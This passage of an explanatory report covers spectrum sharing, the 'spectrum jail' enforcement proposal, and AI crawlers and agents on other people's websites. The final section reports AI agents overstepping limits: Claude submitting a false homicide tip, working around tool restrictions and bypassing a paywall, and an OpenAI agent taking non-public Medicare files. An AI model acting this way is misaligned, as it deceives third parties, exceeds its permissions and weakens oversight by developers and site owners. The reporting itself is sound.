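Under the written rules, if both rivals were below the threshold and far behind GatorWings, the network quickly gave up channels. If only one rival was far below the threshold, the network kept the same number of channels but avoided that rival's. If everyone was above the threshold and a rival reported a higher score, the network quickly took more channels. It took unused channels first, then those of rivals that were above the threshold or ahead of it. Shea and Wong kept a similar order in their later experiment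 and gave a second reason for it, which was that taking a higher-scoring network's channels also interferes with that network.

The learning program identified each rival by characteristics of its messages on the side channel, and learned from earlier matches how much of that rival's spectrum to use. Bowyer and colleagues found ten pairs of matches in which the learning program and the written rules faced the same opponents. The results were about equal in five pairs, the written rules did better in four, and the learning program in one. Ten pairs are few, and the networks were not always in the same positions, so the comparison shows mainly that learning had no clear advantage.

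In the last weeks, rival teams rapidly changed their strategies, and probably their radios too. The learning program had trained on recorded matches and could not keep up, so GatorWings switched to the written rules, which relied on current scores and channel use instead of a particular rival's past behavior. In announcing the result, DARPA nonetheless credited GatorWings with using reinforcement learning to make the most of each pocket of spectrum. Shea concludes that no machine-learning "black box" can solve the sharing problem, and that the team had too little data for training and testing.

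GatorWings' programmers noticed that the learning program had fallen behind and replaced it within weeks. Owners of radios already in use would have to notice such a problem themselves and get new software.

### Reports that rivals could not rely on

Sharing based on need works only if teams report their scores honestly. A team below the threshold had to report its real score, and usually had good reason to, since rivals might then leave it some channels. A team above the threshold could report just the threshold, and most would want to, because under GatorWings' rules reporting a higher score made a team's channels a target. So when every team was doing well, nobody could tell who had capacity to spare.

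A successful team could have gained even more by claiming to be below the threshold. In the earlier example, if B reported 55 instead of 80, Zylinium in aggressive mode would respect B's requests again. DARPA checked some of the reports on scores and spectrum use, but the checks on spectrum use were fairly tolerant. In one qualifying run, Zylinium's error was 17% inside the blocks it had announced and 5% outside them, while the limits were 39% and 17%.

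Zylinium found that some teams reported wrong positions that put their radios implausibly far away, so its software treated any distance over 5 km as 5 km. This limited the error but still made a nearby radio with a false position seem harmless.

In one of the GatorWings practice matches, both rivals reported high scores but achieved low ones. Under the written rules, GatorWings took more channels, as if the rivals were doing well. The learning program, which had data from earlier matches, used fewer. Bowyer and colleagues suggest that it had learned to discount those teams' reports. The result was terrible with both methods because neither rival reached the threshold, and they had never seen either do so in any match. When the score is shared, one team whose radios work badly can hold down everyone's score, even if the others leave it more channels.

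None of these sources establishes that the false reports were deliberate. A software fault would have misled the other networks just as much.

### What announcing intentions was worth

Tilghman said the finalists fitted 3.5 times as many signals into the band as fixed or coarse sharing could, according to RCR Wireless. That figure reflects everything the radios did, not just their use of the side channel. Zylinium once compared its software with and without the part that used rivals' announcements. It reported a "huge" improvement with that part on but gave no number.

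Stojadinovic, de Figueiredo and colleagues note in *SC2 CIL* that the effect was never measured in the contest, because teams could not run the same match in the Colosseum without the side channel. They built a much simpler experiment with radios that did transmit over the air. Between 8 and 40 transmitter-receiver pairs shared 32 channels, and each pair picked a channel at random in every one-second slot. If two pairs picked the same channel, both lost nearly all their data.

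In half of the runs, the pairs announced their choices in advance. If N other pairs had announced the same channel, a pair transmitted with a probability of 1/(N + 1). With two pairs on a channel, for example, each transmitted half the time, so one of them had the channel to itself in half of the slots, and in the rest they either collided or both stayed silent. Announcements raised total throughput by 4 to 12%, with the largest gains when the band was most crowded.

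These percentages seem to be shares of the maximum possible throughput. By simple probability, 40 pairs should achieve about 29% of the maximum without announcements and 43% with them. That 14-point increase is close to the measured one and would mean that nearly 50% more data got through. With eight pairs, the same calculation gives an increase from 80% to 85%.

The experiment leaves out most of what made the contest difficult. It had no networks of several radios, no locations, no incumbents and no false announcements, and all pairs used the same fixed time slots. It also leaves out the most obvious use of an announcement, moving to a free channel. The 40 pairs could have reached 80% of the maximum by taking turns on the 32 channels, so the measured gain is a poor guide to what announcements could achieve. It does show that truthful announcements help even when radios use them very crudely.

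### What the emulator could not test

The emulator let the radar measure signals in a way no real radar can. Yim and colleagues explain that it separated the radar's own signal from those of the competing networks, so the radar could measure each without the other present. A real radar would have to distinguish the interference from its own pulses and their echoes before reporting it.

The side channel ran over cables, which were meant to deliver every message. Shea and Wong suggest that outdoors it could use a wired backbone, a satellite link or a mobile network on another frequency. Any of these can fail. Under Zylinium's rules, the radios stopped when a complaint arrived, so if the connection failed, no complaint would arrive and they would carry on. Under the 3.5 GHz heartbeat, by contrast, a base station that stops receiving replies must stop transmitting.

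Some designs also depended on quirks of the Colosseum. Zylinium recognised a silent radar by a reading of exactly −12 dB, which a real receiver would be unlikely to repeat so exactly. The team also stopped its radios from relaying messages for one another after finding that the links that needed relaying carried no data that scored points. Nobody had cheated, but a device built around its test can do badly elsewhere, as the 5 GHz radar detectors did.

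DARPA planned follow-up tests with standard 5G radios in Salt Lake City. Seskar and Raychaudhuri, of Rutgers University, later helped adapt the collaboration language for COSMOS, a testbed for real-world wireless experiments. NTIA's *IIC for time based spectrum sharing* cites the contest as a basis for sharing some bands under an "everyone informs" model.

Every team and protected incumbent in the contest was connected to the side channel, so all of them could send information. A receiver without a connection could not have reserved a channel or sent a complaint.

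## Punishing radios that cheat: the spectrum jail proposal

In the DARPA contest, networks lost points when they interfered with an incumbent. Radios in ordinary use have no score, so a regulator needs another penalty to deter interference. Anant Sahai's group at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed one it calls spectrum jail, in which a radio that causes harmful interference receives a command to stay silent on all its frequencies for a while.

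In the spectrum jail proposal, a radio cheats if it transmits whether or not the primary user is active. *Crime and Punishment for Cognitive Radios* (Woyach, Sahai and colleagues, 2008) modelled when a radio gains from cheating and how to assign blame for interference. *Building trust into light-handed regulations for cognitive radio* (Woyach, 2013) developed the model into a full scheme.

### Good designs that no laboratory can approve

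A group of radios might pool their readings and conclude that the nearest television mast is too far away for them to disturb any viewers. They may well be right, but a laboratory cannot certify the group, because it can't rule out that all the radios will one day be behind the same building, where they could all disturb viewers without detecting the mast. Woyach also imagines a network in shielded underground rooms. It would harm nobody, even directly beneath a mast, until someone installed the same equipment above ground.

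A policy engine would not help, because it would rely on the same misleading readings. Approval is also slow. An FCC task force recommended spectrum sharing in 2002, but the first commercial device for the television bands did not receive approval until 2012.

*A technical framework for light-handed regulation of cognitive radios* (Sahai, Woyach and colleagues, 2009) proposes reducing certification to two main requirements. Every radio must build an identity into its signal and obey jail commands sent to that identity. Designers could then use any method of finding free channels, because a radio that used a bad one would keep going to jail.

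In Etkin and colleagues' model, the bystander cannot retaliate against selfish systems. Spectrum jail also helps this bystander, because the regulator retaliates on its behalf.

### An identity made of silences

A receiver often cannot decode the signal interfering with it, so a name broadcast in that signal may not help identify the radio. Sahai and colleagues instead divide time into slots and give each radio its own pattern of "taboo" slots, in which it cannot transmit. The receiver then only needs to record when the interference occurred.

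Suppose that in every eight slots, radio A must be silent in slots 2 and 5, radio B in 3 and 8, and radio C in 1 and 6. A receiver suffers interference in slots 1, 2, 5 and 6. A cannot have caused the interference in slots 2 and 5, and C cannot have caused it in 1 and 6, so if one of the three radios caused all of it, it was B.

Identifying the culprit takes more evidence when there are many radios. If each radio is silent in a random quarter of its slots, an innocent radio has a 75% chance of being free to transmit in any given damaged slot. The chance that it was free in all of 17 damaged slots is below 1%. With 100 innocent radios nearby, it takes 33 damaged slots to bring the chance that any of them was free in every one below 1%. Requiring fewer silent slots wastes less airtime but slows the investigation. If radios are silent in only a tenth of their slots, clearing a single innocent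 radio with the same confidence takes 44 damaged slots instead of 17.

Real evidence is harder to interpret because noise also destroys data, and two culprits can each cause losses while the other is silent. An investigator would therefore have to compare the share of data the victim loses during a radio's taboo slots with the share it loses at other times. If losses fall from 12% to 2% whenever B has to be silent, B is probably responsible for most of them, although this method will still send some innocent radios to jail.

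### How long a sentence has to be

A simplified model shows how false convictions limit deterrence. Suppose honest use of the band is worth v per slot and cheating adds g. The regulator catches a cheating radio with probability p per slot and convicts an honest one with probability q. A convicted radio earns nothing for an average of T slots.

An honest radio transmits for 1/q slots on average before a false conviction, then spends T slots in jail. It is therefore free for a share 1/(1 + qT) of the time and earns v/(1 + qT) per slot. By the same reasoning, a cheating radio earns (v + g)/(1 + pT). Cheating fails to pay if

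v/(1 + qT) > (v + g)/(1 + pT)

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in T gives

T > g / (vp − (v + g)q)

as long as the denominator is positive. If v = 1, g = 0.5, p = 0.05 and q = 0.005, the sentence must exceed about 11.8 slots. With a sentence of 12 slots, a cheating radio spends 37.5% of its time in jail and an honest one 5.7%. The table keeps the other values fixed and changes only the rate of false convictions.

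| Chance of convicting an honest radio, per slot | Sentence must exceed | Honest radio's time in jail at that sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.3 slots | 1% |
| 0.5% | 11.8 slots | 5.6% |
| 2% | 25 slots | 33% |
| 3% | 100 slots | 75% |
| 3.5% | no sentence works | – |

In the last row, the regulator convicts cheating radios only 1.4 times as often as honest ones. A cheating radio gains 1.5 times as much per free slot, which more than offsets the extra convictions, so with evidence this poor, no sentence is long enough to deter cheating.

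### Something to lose

Woyach's own model includes the time a radio spends checking for the primary user and how often the primary user is active. If a radio can use only the primary user's band, no single jail sentence deters cheating in every case. Suppose the primary user is active 90% of the time, and during that time the regulator catches 80% of cheating radios and wrongly convicts 10% of honest ones. A cheating radio gets ten times as much airtime between sentences as an honest one but goes to jail only eight times as often. A radio still gains by cheating because an honest radio has so little airtime to lose.

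Woyach's solution is to require every radio to have a home band, such as an unlicensed band, where it need not look for a primary user. A jail sentence silences the radio there too. The sentence now only has to make cheating less attractive than staying in the home band. If the home band is worth β times as much as the primary user's band, this requires

T > 1 / (pβ)

where p is the share of time the primary user is active multiplied by the chance of catching a cheating radio while it is. The simplified formula gives the same result if v = β, g = 1 and q = 0. A radio that stays in its home band can't go to jail in this version, which is why q is zero. If it can, the two formulas still match, with q as the rate of false convictions in the home band.

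The formula does not depend on how well a radio senses, so the regulator can set one jail sentence for all radios with the same home band. Suppose the primary user is active 20% of the time and, during that time, the regulator catches 80% of cheating radios. The sentence must then exceed 6.25 slots if the home band is as valuable as the shared band, or 62.5 slots if it is worth only a tenth as much.

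A cheap, disposable radio may have nothing to lose even if it has a home band. If its owner replaces it whenever it goes to jail, the length of the sentence no longer matters, and, ignoring false convictions, cheating is profitable whenever a new radio costs less than g/p. In the first example, g/p is the value of ten slots of honest use. If a slot lasts a second, no radio is that cheap. But if the regulator catches a cheating radio only once in a million slots, cheating is profitable with any radio that costs less than the value of about six days of honest use. An identity that exists only in software, such as an AI agent's account, may cost almost nothing to replace.

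The regulator could instead jail every radio that belongs to the same owner. That would require a lasting identity tied to a person or company, and Woyach considers jail's ability to work without one an advantage.

### Primary users that are rarely active

A primary user that transmits only 1% of the time leaves the most room for sharing but is the hardest to protect. A cheating radio rarely collides with it and so rarely goes to jail, while an honest radio has to keep checking for it. With the same 80% chance of catching a collision and β = 1, the jail sentence must exceed 125 slots.

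Applying that sentence everywhere would penalize honest radios near busier primary users. Take a radio near a primary user that is active half the time, with a 0.5% chance per slot of a false conviction. A sentence of 6.25 slots would keep it in jail 3% of the time, and one of 125 slots would keep it there 38% of the time. With the longer sentence, the radio would carry more traffic by staying in its home band, and the gaps that sharing was meant to fill would stay empty.

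Woyach therefore suggests a "use it or lose it" rule, under which a primary user gets protection only if it is active for some minimum share of the time. The rule would be unacceptable for emergency services, which may be silent for weeks and then need the band immediately. They could have a beacon that sends every secondary radio to its home band, or keep a band of their own.

### Serving the sentence

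Woyach would run the jail through databases like those for television white spaces. A radio would regularly request a token that lets it look for free channels. If it had caused interference, it would instead receive a jail token and be barred from transmitting until its sentence ended.

This gives the radio more freedom than a database that assigns channels would. Suppose a primary user is active in 30% of slots, at random, and a database can assign only blocks of ten slots. All ten slots in a block are free less than 3% of the time, so even a database that had the primary user's schedule in advance could assign almost no blocks. A radio with a token can use each free slot it finds.

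Silence is a weak punishment for a battery-powered device if energy matters more than speed, so the jail sentence would also make the radio waste power. MIT LIDS's *Wireless World*, a profile of Sahai, describes a version in which a jailed transmitter sends data more slowly and has to "sing" gibberish on a frequency set aside for it.

Fines are the more familiar penalty, and the FCC has used them for radar interference. Woyach prefers jail partly because a regulator can more easily estimate how much airtime a radio gains by cheating than what that airtime is worth to its owner. Fines can also be treated as prices. Some parents fined for collecting their children late from school see the fine as payment for a few hours' childcare. A wealthy network operator could likewise pay to interfere, whereas jail takes away the airtime it gained.

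### Primary users that cry wolf

The spectrum jail depends on reports of interference, and the primary user is usually best placed to make them. The primary user also has a motive to report interference that never happened, since enough convictions will drive a secondary user back to its home band.

Woyach suggests penalizing each report, perhaps by giving the primary user a short jail sentence of its own. If the penalty is too harsh, the primary user will put up with real interference, and if it is too light, it will benefit from false reports. No single penalty prevents false reports in every case. The regulator can only make it as harsh as possible without discouraging true reports, and try to reduce false convictions from other causes.

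A primary user can also drive others away without lying, by transmitting gibberish so that the band is seldom free. Woyach would prefer that the primary user let a secondary user of its choice, a "band-sitter", use that time instead. The band would then carry useful traffic, though the primary user would decide who may share it.

Muthukumar and Sahai (2017), in *Fundamental Limits on Ex-Post Enforcement and Implications for Spectrum Rights*, analyse this conflict as a game between one primary and one secondary user. They show that a regulator can set penalties that protect the primary user from too much harmful interference, whichever secondary user arrives. The regulator cannot guarantee every secondary user that the primary user will never make false reports. Only "compatible" secondary users can rely on that, and only when the band offers them enough opportunity. The 2017 conference version,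 which has the same title, adds that the primary user cannot count on secondary users always being honest, though a regulator can credibly promise it a limit on harm.

### Harm before the sentence

A cheating radio with a 5% chance of being detected in each slot interferes for 20 slots on average before it goes to jail. If a slot lasts a second, a television viewer loses 20 seconds of a programme. The same gap in a weather radar's display could hide a microburst from a pilot about to land, and punishing the radio afterwards would not undo a crash. Peha holds that a responsible regulator keeps potentially harmful devices off the market.

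Deterrence also works only on those who choose whether to cheat. The owners of the apparently legal radios in San Juan may not have known that their radar detectors had failed. Jail would still have silenced these radios for a time, and a manufacturer that expected repeated sentences would have had a reason to test its detectors against real radars. Woyach extends the model to honest radios that cause harm by mistake, making their jail sentences long enough that they retreat to their home bands. This limits how long a fault can do damage, but only after some harm has occurred.

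### Finding the culprit

The model assumes that convictions follow quickly, but the usual process of complaint, investigation and order can take days to years. Bustamante, Das and colleagues explain in *Toward Automated Enforcement of Radio Interference* why this process is hard to automate. The enforcer is not the intended receiver, so it may know little about the signal's format. The signal may reach the enforcer faintly, after reflecting off buildings, and several transmitters may be active at once.

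They describe a method that hides each radio's identity in tiny shifts in its frequency, which the intended receiver can ignore. Unlike taboo slots, this doesn't reduce airtime. Several listening stations combine their measurements to recover the identity from a weak signal. A dedicated network of such stations would be too expensive, so Bustamante and colleagues would pay secondary users to let their radios help, and give less weight to reports from radios that prove unreliable. *'See Something, Say Something' Crowdsourced Enforcement of Spectrum Policies* (2016) reports that a crowdsourced system detected violations with more than 90% accuracy and could locate their source.

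Delay weakens deterrence even if the culprit is eventually caught. In a simulation of spectrum sharing, Bustamante and colleagues borrow a rule from research on tax evasion. A user breaks the rules if the perceived chance of getting caught is below

1 / (1 + fd/(1 + r)^t)

Here f is the penalty relative to the gain, d is the enforcer's detection rate, r is the rate at which the user discounts the future, and t is the delay before detection. If f is 9, d is 0.5 and r is 10% per period, the threshold is 18% with immediate detection and 37% with a ten-period delay. A user who puts the chance at 25% would comply if detection were immediate but cheat if it took ten periods.

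Automation works best for users who are trying to comply. Bustamante and colleagues expect rogue users to hide their transmissions and keep changing their methods, so each case would need its own investigation. A radio whose owner has removed the identity code and the jail software is outside the scheme, and someone has to find it by other means. The scheme can help a bystander whose equipment can't record interference, such as an ordinary television, only if a nearby monitoring station records it instead.

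### Imitating the primary user

An attacker can transmit a signal that resembles the primary user's. Honest radios then leave the channel, and the attacker has it to itself. Pu (2013), in *Primary User Emulation Detection in Cognitive Radio Networks*, studies how to detect such imitators. One check is the signal's origin, since a real television broadcast should come from the direction of the mast. This check is less useful for wireless microphones or warships, which have no fixed position.

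Jail would give imitators another way to do harm. An attacker could pose as the primary user and file false complaints, unless the regulator verified who sent them. It could also frame another radio by interfering only in the slots when that radio may transmit. Certification is supposed to prevent a radio from copying another's pattern, but an attacker can build or modify an uncertified transmitter. An investigator would therefore need further evidence, such as the direction the interference came from, before jailing a radio.

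### No regulator has tried it

No regulator is known to have adopted spectrum jails. The FCC has some of the tools it would need, since the television database and the 3.5 GHz coordinator can each shut out a particular device. But it uses these powers to remove faulty devices and clear channels, and has not set sentences to make cheating unprofitable. Its rules also don't require taboo slots or any similar identity code in the signal.

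## AI agents and crawlers on other people's websites

Websites run on servers that their owners pay for and other people rely on. AI developers send crawlers, programs that download pages automatically, to collect text and images for training. Chatbots fetch pages to answer users' questions, and AI agents also fill in forms, query databases and place orders.

The bystanders are a site's operator, its other visitors and anyone whose details are in its records. Too many requests slow the site for its readers and add to the operator's bills. A false submission wastes the time of whoever has to check it. An agent that reaches data it has no permission to see can expose information about people who have never visited the site. None of these bystanders has the formal priority that a weather radar has over Wi-Fi, although operators can generally refuse to serve visitors they don't want.

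### The load on Wikimedia and open-source projects

*How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (2025), by Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto of the foundation that runs Wikipedia, reports that downloads of images and video used 50% more bandwidth in early 2025 than in January 2024. Most of the growth came from automated programs collecting freely licensed images.

A bot's page view also tends to cost Wikimedia more than a person's. Readers mostly want the same popular pages, and Wikimedia keeps copies of those in data centres near them. Crawlers also request pages that hardly anyone reads, which the core data centres must supply. Bots made about 35% of page views but caused 65% of the most expensive traffic, about three and a half times as much per view as people did.

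Bot traffic uses up the capacity a site reserves for busy days. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his Wikipedia page had 2.8 million views in a day, and many readers also played a long video of a 1980 debate. Network traffic doubled, which filled some of Wikimedia's connections for about an hour and slowed the site for some people. Wikimedia's engineers say that bots leave them less room for such events.

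Wikimedia has also mistaken bots for people. In *New User Trends on Wikipedia* (2025), Marshall Miller describes a surge of apparently human traffic in May and June 2025, mostly from Brazil. Wikimedia later improved its detection and found that much of the surge came from bots designed to look like readers. In the corrected figures, human page views were about 8% lower than a year earlier.

Smaller projects have less capacity to spare. Read the Docs, which hosts manuals for open-source software, reported in 2024 that one crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes in a month, which cost more than $5,000. After it blocked AI crawlers, its download traffic fell from 800 to 200 gigabytes a day. Drew DeVault, founder of the code-hosting service SourceHut, wrote in March 2025 about spending between 20% and 100% of any given week's working time dealing with AI crawlers. In a survey that year by COAR, an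 association of research repositories, more than 90% of the 66 members that replied had encountered aggressive bots, usually more than once a week. Repositories with problems were probably more likely to reply, however.

Website operators often have to guess whether a crawler belongs to an AI company, because many crawlers send no name or a false one. Their defences can also block legitimate users. In 2025 an administrator of Fedora, a version of Linux, temporarily blocked all traffic from Brazil to one of its sites to keep it running, which shut out Brazilian programmers as well as the bots.

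### A request in a text file

The oldest protection against crawlers is robots.txt, a text file that lists the parts of a site that its owner does not want particular crawlers to visit. Martijn Koster proposed it in 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, made it a formal standard in 2022. It is an etiquette, like listen-before-talk on Wi-Fi. The standard states that the rules do not control access, and a crawler that ignores the file still receives the page.

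The standard also covers outdated or missing instructions. A crawler should not normally rely on its copy of the file for more than 24 hours, much like a device that uses the television database. It must treat the whole site as closed if a server error prevents it from reading the file, but it may crawl anywhere on the site if the file does not exist. An owner who has never heard of robots.txt therefore gets no protection. Liu, Luo and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists for *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), and more than half did not know of robots.txt.

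Several studies have checked whether crawlers obey robots.txt. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, changed the file on their university's websites and watched 130 self-declared bots for 40 days. The new instructions ranged from pausing between requests to staying off the sites entirely. Bots were less likely to follow stricter instructions, and crawlers for AI search engines rarely checked the file.

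Liu and colleagues found that most crawlers that large companies used to collect training data obeyed robots.txt, though ByteDance's was an exception. They also found that most bots that fetched pages for AI assistants did not obey it. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge bots, reported that the share of AI bot requests that violated robots.txt rose from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024 to 13.3% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit benefits when publishers distrust robots.txt, and its customers are not a random sample of the web. All these studies undercount bots that pass for people.

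Ignoring robots.txt may have few legal consequences in the United States. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York, Sidney Stein, dismissed a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had illegally bypassed a technical protection by ignoring the file. Stein compared robots.txt to a sign asking people to keep off the grass. The ruling concerned one provision of copyright law and did not decide whether the copying itself was legal.

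The file is also too crude for owners who want to appear in search results but not in training data. In 2025 the IETF set up a working group to define a standard vocabulary for such preferences. Crawlers could still ignore the new terms.

### Slowing crawlers down

A server can return a "too many requests" error that includes how long to wait before trying again. Google's crawler slows down when a site returns many of these errors. This is somewhat like a Wi-Fi device waiting longer after a collision, except that the crawler can receive an explicit error from the server.

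Servers can also enforce a limit by refusing further requests from the same internet address, but a crawler that spreads its requests over many addresses stays below it. DeVault described crawlers that used tens of thousands of addresses, most of them in people's homes, each making no more than one request over any period SourceHut tried to measure. Together, such requests can overload a site, much as aggregate interference from many radios can disrupt a receiver. Suppose a site can handle 300 requests a second and allows each address one request a second. If 30,000 addresses each send one request a minute, the site receives 500 a second and fails, although each address has used only a sixtieth of its allowance.

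Some open-source projects therefore make every new visitor's browser do a small computation. Anubis, a program that Xe Iaso released in January 2025, gives the browser a puzzle that can be solved only by trial and error. At a difficulty of four, this takes about 65,000 attempts on average. When GNOME, which makes desktop software for Linux, installed Anubis, only 3% of the 81,000 requests made over two and a half hours passed. Most of the rest probably came from bots, though some people may have left before their browser finished.

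A slow phone that makes 100,000 attempts a second needs about two thirds of a second to solve the puzzle, while a server that makes ten million needs less than a hundredth of a second. The puzzle stops crawlers whose programmers have not bothered to solve it, but it would hardly burden an AI company that wanted to get in.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

Agents can do harm with a single request. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which its Claude models ran commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form, reached restricted data or got round limits on their own tools. Some cases involved US government websites. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that in one of these, Claude obtained total vote counts from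 Georgia that are normally sold. It did not open or change any voter registration records.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On 18 July, the model reached a page about an unsolved killing that had a Philadelphia police form for tips. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description, and submitted the form without a name.

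Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. It attributes most of the other cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot finish a task.

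The police website had marked the tip as spam, so no detective spent time on it. But the police did not know an AI model had sent it until Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable" and pointed out that such cases involve grieving families. A more convincing tip with a working contact address might have passed the filter.

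Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably detects such behaviour. It has also moved some public tests offline or stopped running them, and is moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment. It is changing the models' training, but says that training alone is not yet enough.

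Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic built tools that blocked all the described cases in its own tests. Passing such tests is necessary, but the 5 GHz radar detectors also recognised their test signals and then missed real radars. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, welcomed Anthropic's disclosure and said it showed the need for independent verification.

### The Medicare portal

A month before the false tip, an OpenAI agent breached a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released to parliament. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the safeguards its public models usually have, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency,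 then retrieved both public and non-public files from the Medicare site.

OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for the site, that it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records or other personal information. The people whose records Medicare holds therefore seem to have escaped harm, but they have to rely largely on OpenAI's review for that assurance.

In both incidents, nearly three months passed before the developer told the website's owner.

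| | Philadelphia police | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | 18 July | 19 June |
| Developer identified it | 28 September, after 72 days | by 12 August, within 54 days |
| Developer notified the owner | 7 October, 9 days later | 10 September, at least 29 days later |
| Total delay | 81 days | 83 days |

The police and CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) give the date as 7 October, while Anthropic's report gives 8 October. By comparison, the coordinator at 3.5 GHz has five minutes to clear a channel for a warship.

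Detection took most of the time in Philadelphia. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had recorded the incident by mid-August but did not report it for another four weeks, when it emailed an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the late disclosure.

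OpenAI found the breach by searching back through billions of test and training runs. It has begun to publish such cases, and Fortune counts six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in September. The Australian government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

Developers still decide whether to disclose such incidents. Bot Mutiny also reports that Google's Gemini model entered three companies' websites during a security test in May, and that Google did not disclose this until the *Wall Street Journal* approached it.

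### Signing each request

A site owner could respond faster if each request showed who sent it. Bots usually name themselves in a line of text called the user agent, but any program can copy another's name. Some companies also publish the internet addresses their bots use, though these lists change and several companies may share an address in a cloud data centre.

Web Bot Auth, a method that the IETF is turning into a standard, replaces the name with a digital signature:

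1. The bot's operator creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one on its own web domain.
2. For each request, the bot uses the private key to sign a short text that includes the name of the site it is visiting and the time when the signature expires.
3. The site fetches the public key from the operator's domain and checks the signature.

An impostor cannot make a valid signature without the private key. A copied signature fails on any other site because the signed text names the site it was made for, and it works there only until it expires.

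If Claude had signed its request to the Philadelphia site, the police could have rejected the tip automatically or asked Anthropic about it the next day. But a signature only proves who controls the key, not that the bot is harmless, and anyone can register a new domain for a few dollars. Sites might respond by admitting only bots they already know, which would favour large companies over a student with a new search engine.

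The IETF set up its working group on Web Bot Auth in 2025, and the specification was still a draft in early 2026, but some companies have already adopted it. OpenAI signs requests from its ChatGPT agent, and Amazon offers signing in a browser service that developers can rent for their agents. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for about a fifth of all websites, checks the signatures. Unsigned requests are still normal, so a site cannot treat a missing signature as evidence of bad intent.

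### Identifying an individual agent

Millions of agents may share one company's signature. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, its own identifier. A website could use the identifier to look up the system's safety certifications or find out whom to contact if the agent malfunctions. An investigator could use it to connect several incidents to the same agent.

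*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents also prove whom they act for. The user would issue a digital token that names the agent and lists what it may do. This builds on the system that lets people log in to one website with an account from another. If the token set a $50 spending limit, a shop could accept orders up to that amount and refuse one for $500. However, a lasting identifier could reduce privacy by letting websites track a person's agent from one site to the next.

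Most of these schemes are still proposals. In February 2026 NIST published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for agents and asked for comments. The 2025 edition of the *AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 agents by academic researchers, found that most had no documented practice of identifying themselves to people as AI.

### Blocking and charging

Since July 2025 Cloudflare has blocked AI crawlers by default on new websites that join its service. In December 2025 its chief executive said it had blocked 416 billion AI bot requests in five months. Blocking works best on bots that identify themselves, so it can penalise operators for being open and encourage them to disguise their bots.

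A site can hardly block Google's crawler. As of early 2026, Google used it for both search and the AI summaries above the results, so a publisher that blocked it to stay out of the summaries would also disappear from search. In January 2026, the UK's competition authority proposed requiring Google to let publishers opt out of the summaries while staying in search.

Blocking can also harm other bystanders. Some news publishers have restricted the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that preserves old webpages, because they feared AI companies would take their articles from its copies. These restrictions also deprive future readers and historians of that record.

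Websites can also charge crawlers for access. In 2025, Cloudflare began testing a system in which a site responds to a crawler's request with a price, and the crawler either pays or doesn't get the page. The system requires reliable identification because Cloudflare must know whom to bill. Wikimedia sells large users a separate feed of its articles, and announced in January 2026 that its customers included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Perplexity. The feed brings in money and reduces the load on Wikimedia's public servers, but paying is voluntary because companies can take the same pages for free.

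### Must a user's agent identify itself?

AI companies disagree about whether the rules for crawlers in a website's robots.txt file apply to a program that fetches a page at a person's request. Google says in its documentation that such programs generally ignore the rules, and OpenAI says in its documentation that the rules may not apply to them. Anthropic says its program obeys the rules.

In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of using undisclosed crawlers to read sites that had blocked its declared ones. Cloudflare had set up new websites that were closed to all bots, and Perplexity's service still answered questions about their contents. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's, and that an assistant fetching a page for a user is not a crawler.

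In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity in a similar dispute. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an agent that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon sued under federal and Californian laws against unauthorised computer access, alleging that Perplexity disguised the agent as an ordinary browser and continued after Amazon told it to stop. Amazon argues that services that buy on a customer's behalf should operate openly and respect a shop's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. It also says the agent puts customers' data at risk.

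Perplexity's *Bullying is Not Innovation* (2025) argues that an agent acting on a user's instructions has the same rights as the user and does not have to identify itself separately. It accuses Amazon of wanting people to see advertisements that an agent would skip. Both companies have a commercial interest, since Amazon is developing its own shopping agents.

In March 2026 Maxine Chesney, a federal judge in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction that barred Perplexity from using its Comet agent in password-protected parts of Amazon's site. Chesney found that Amazon was likely to win because Comet entered accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, put the order on hold later that month.

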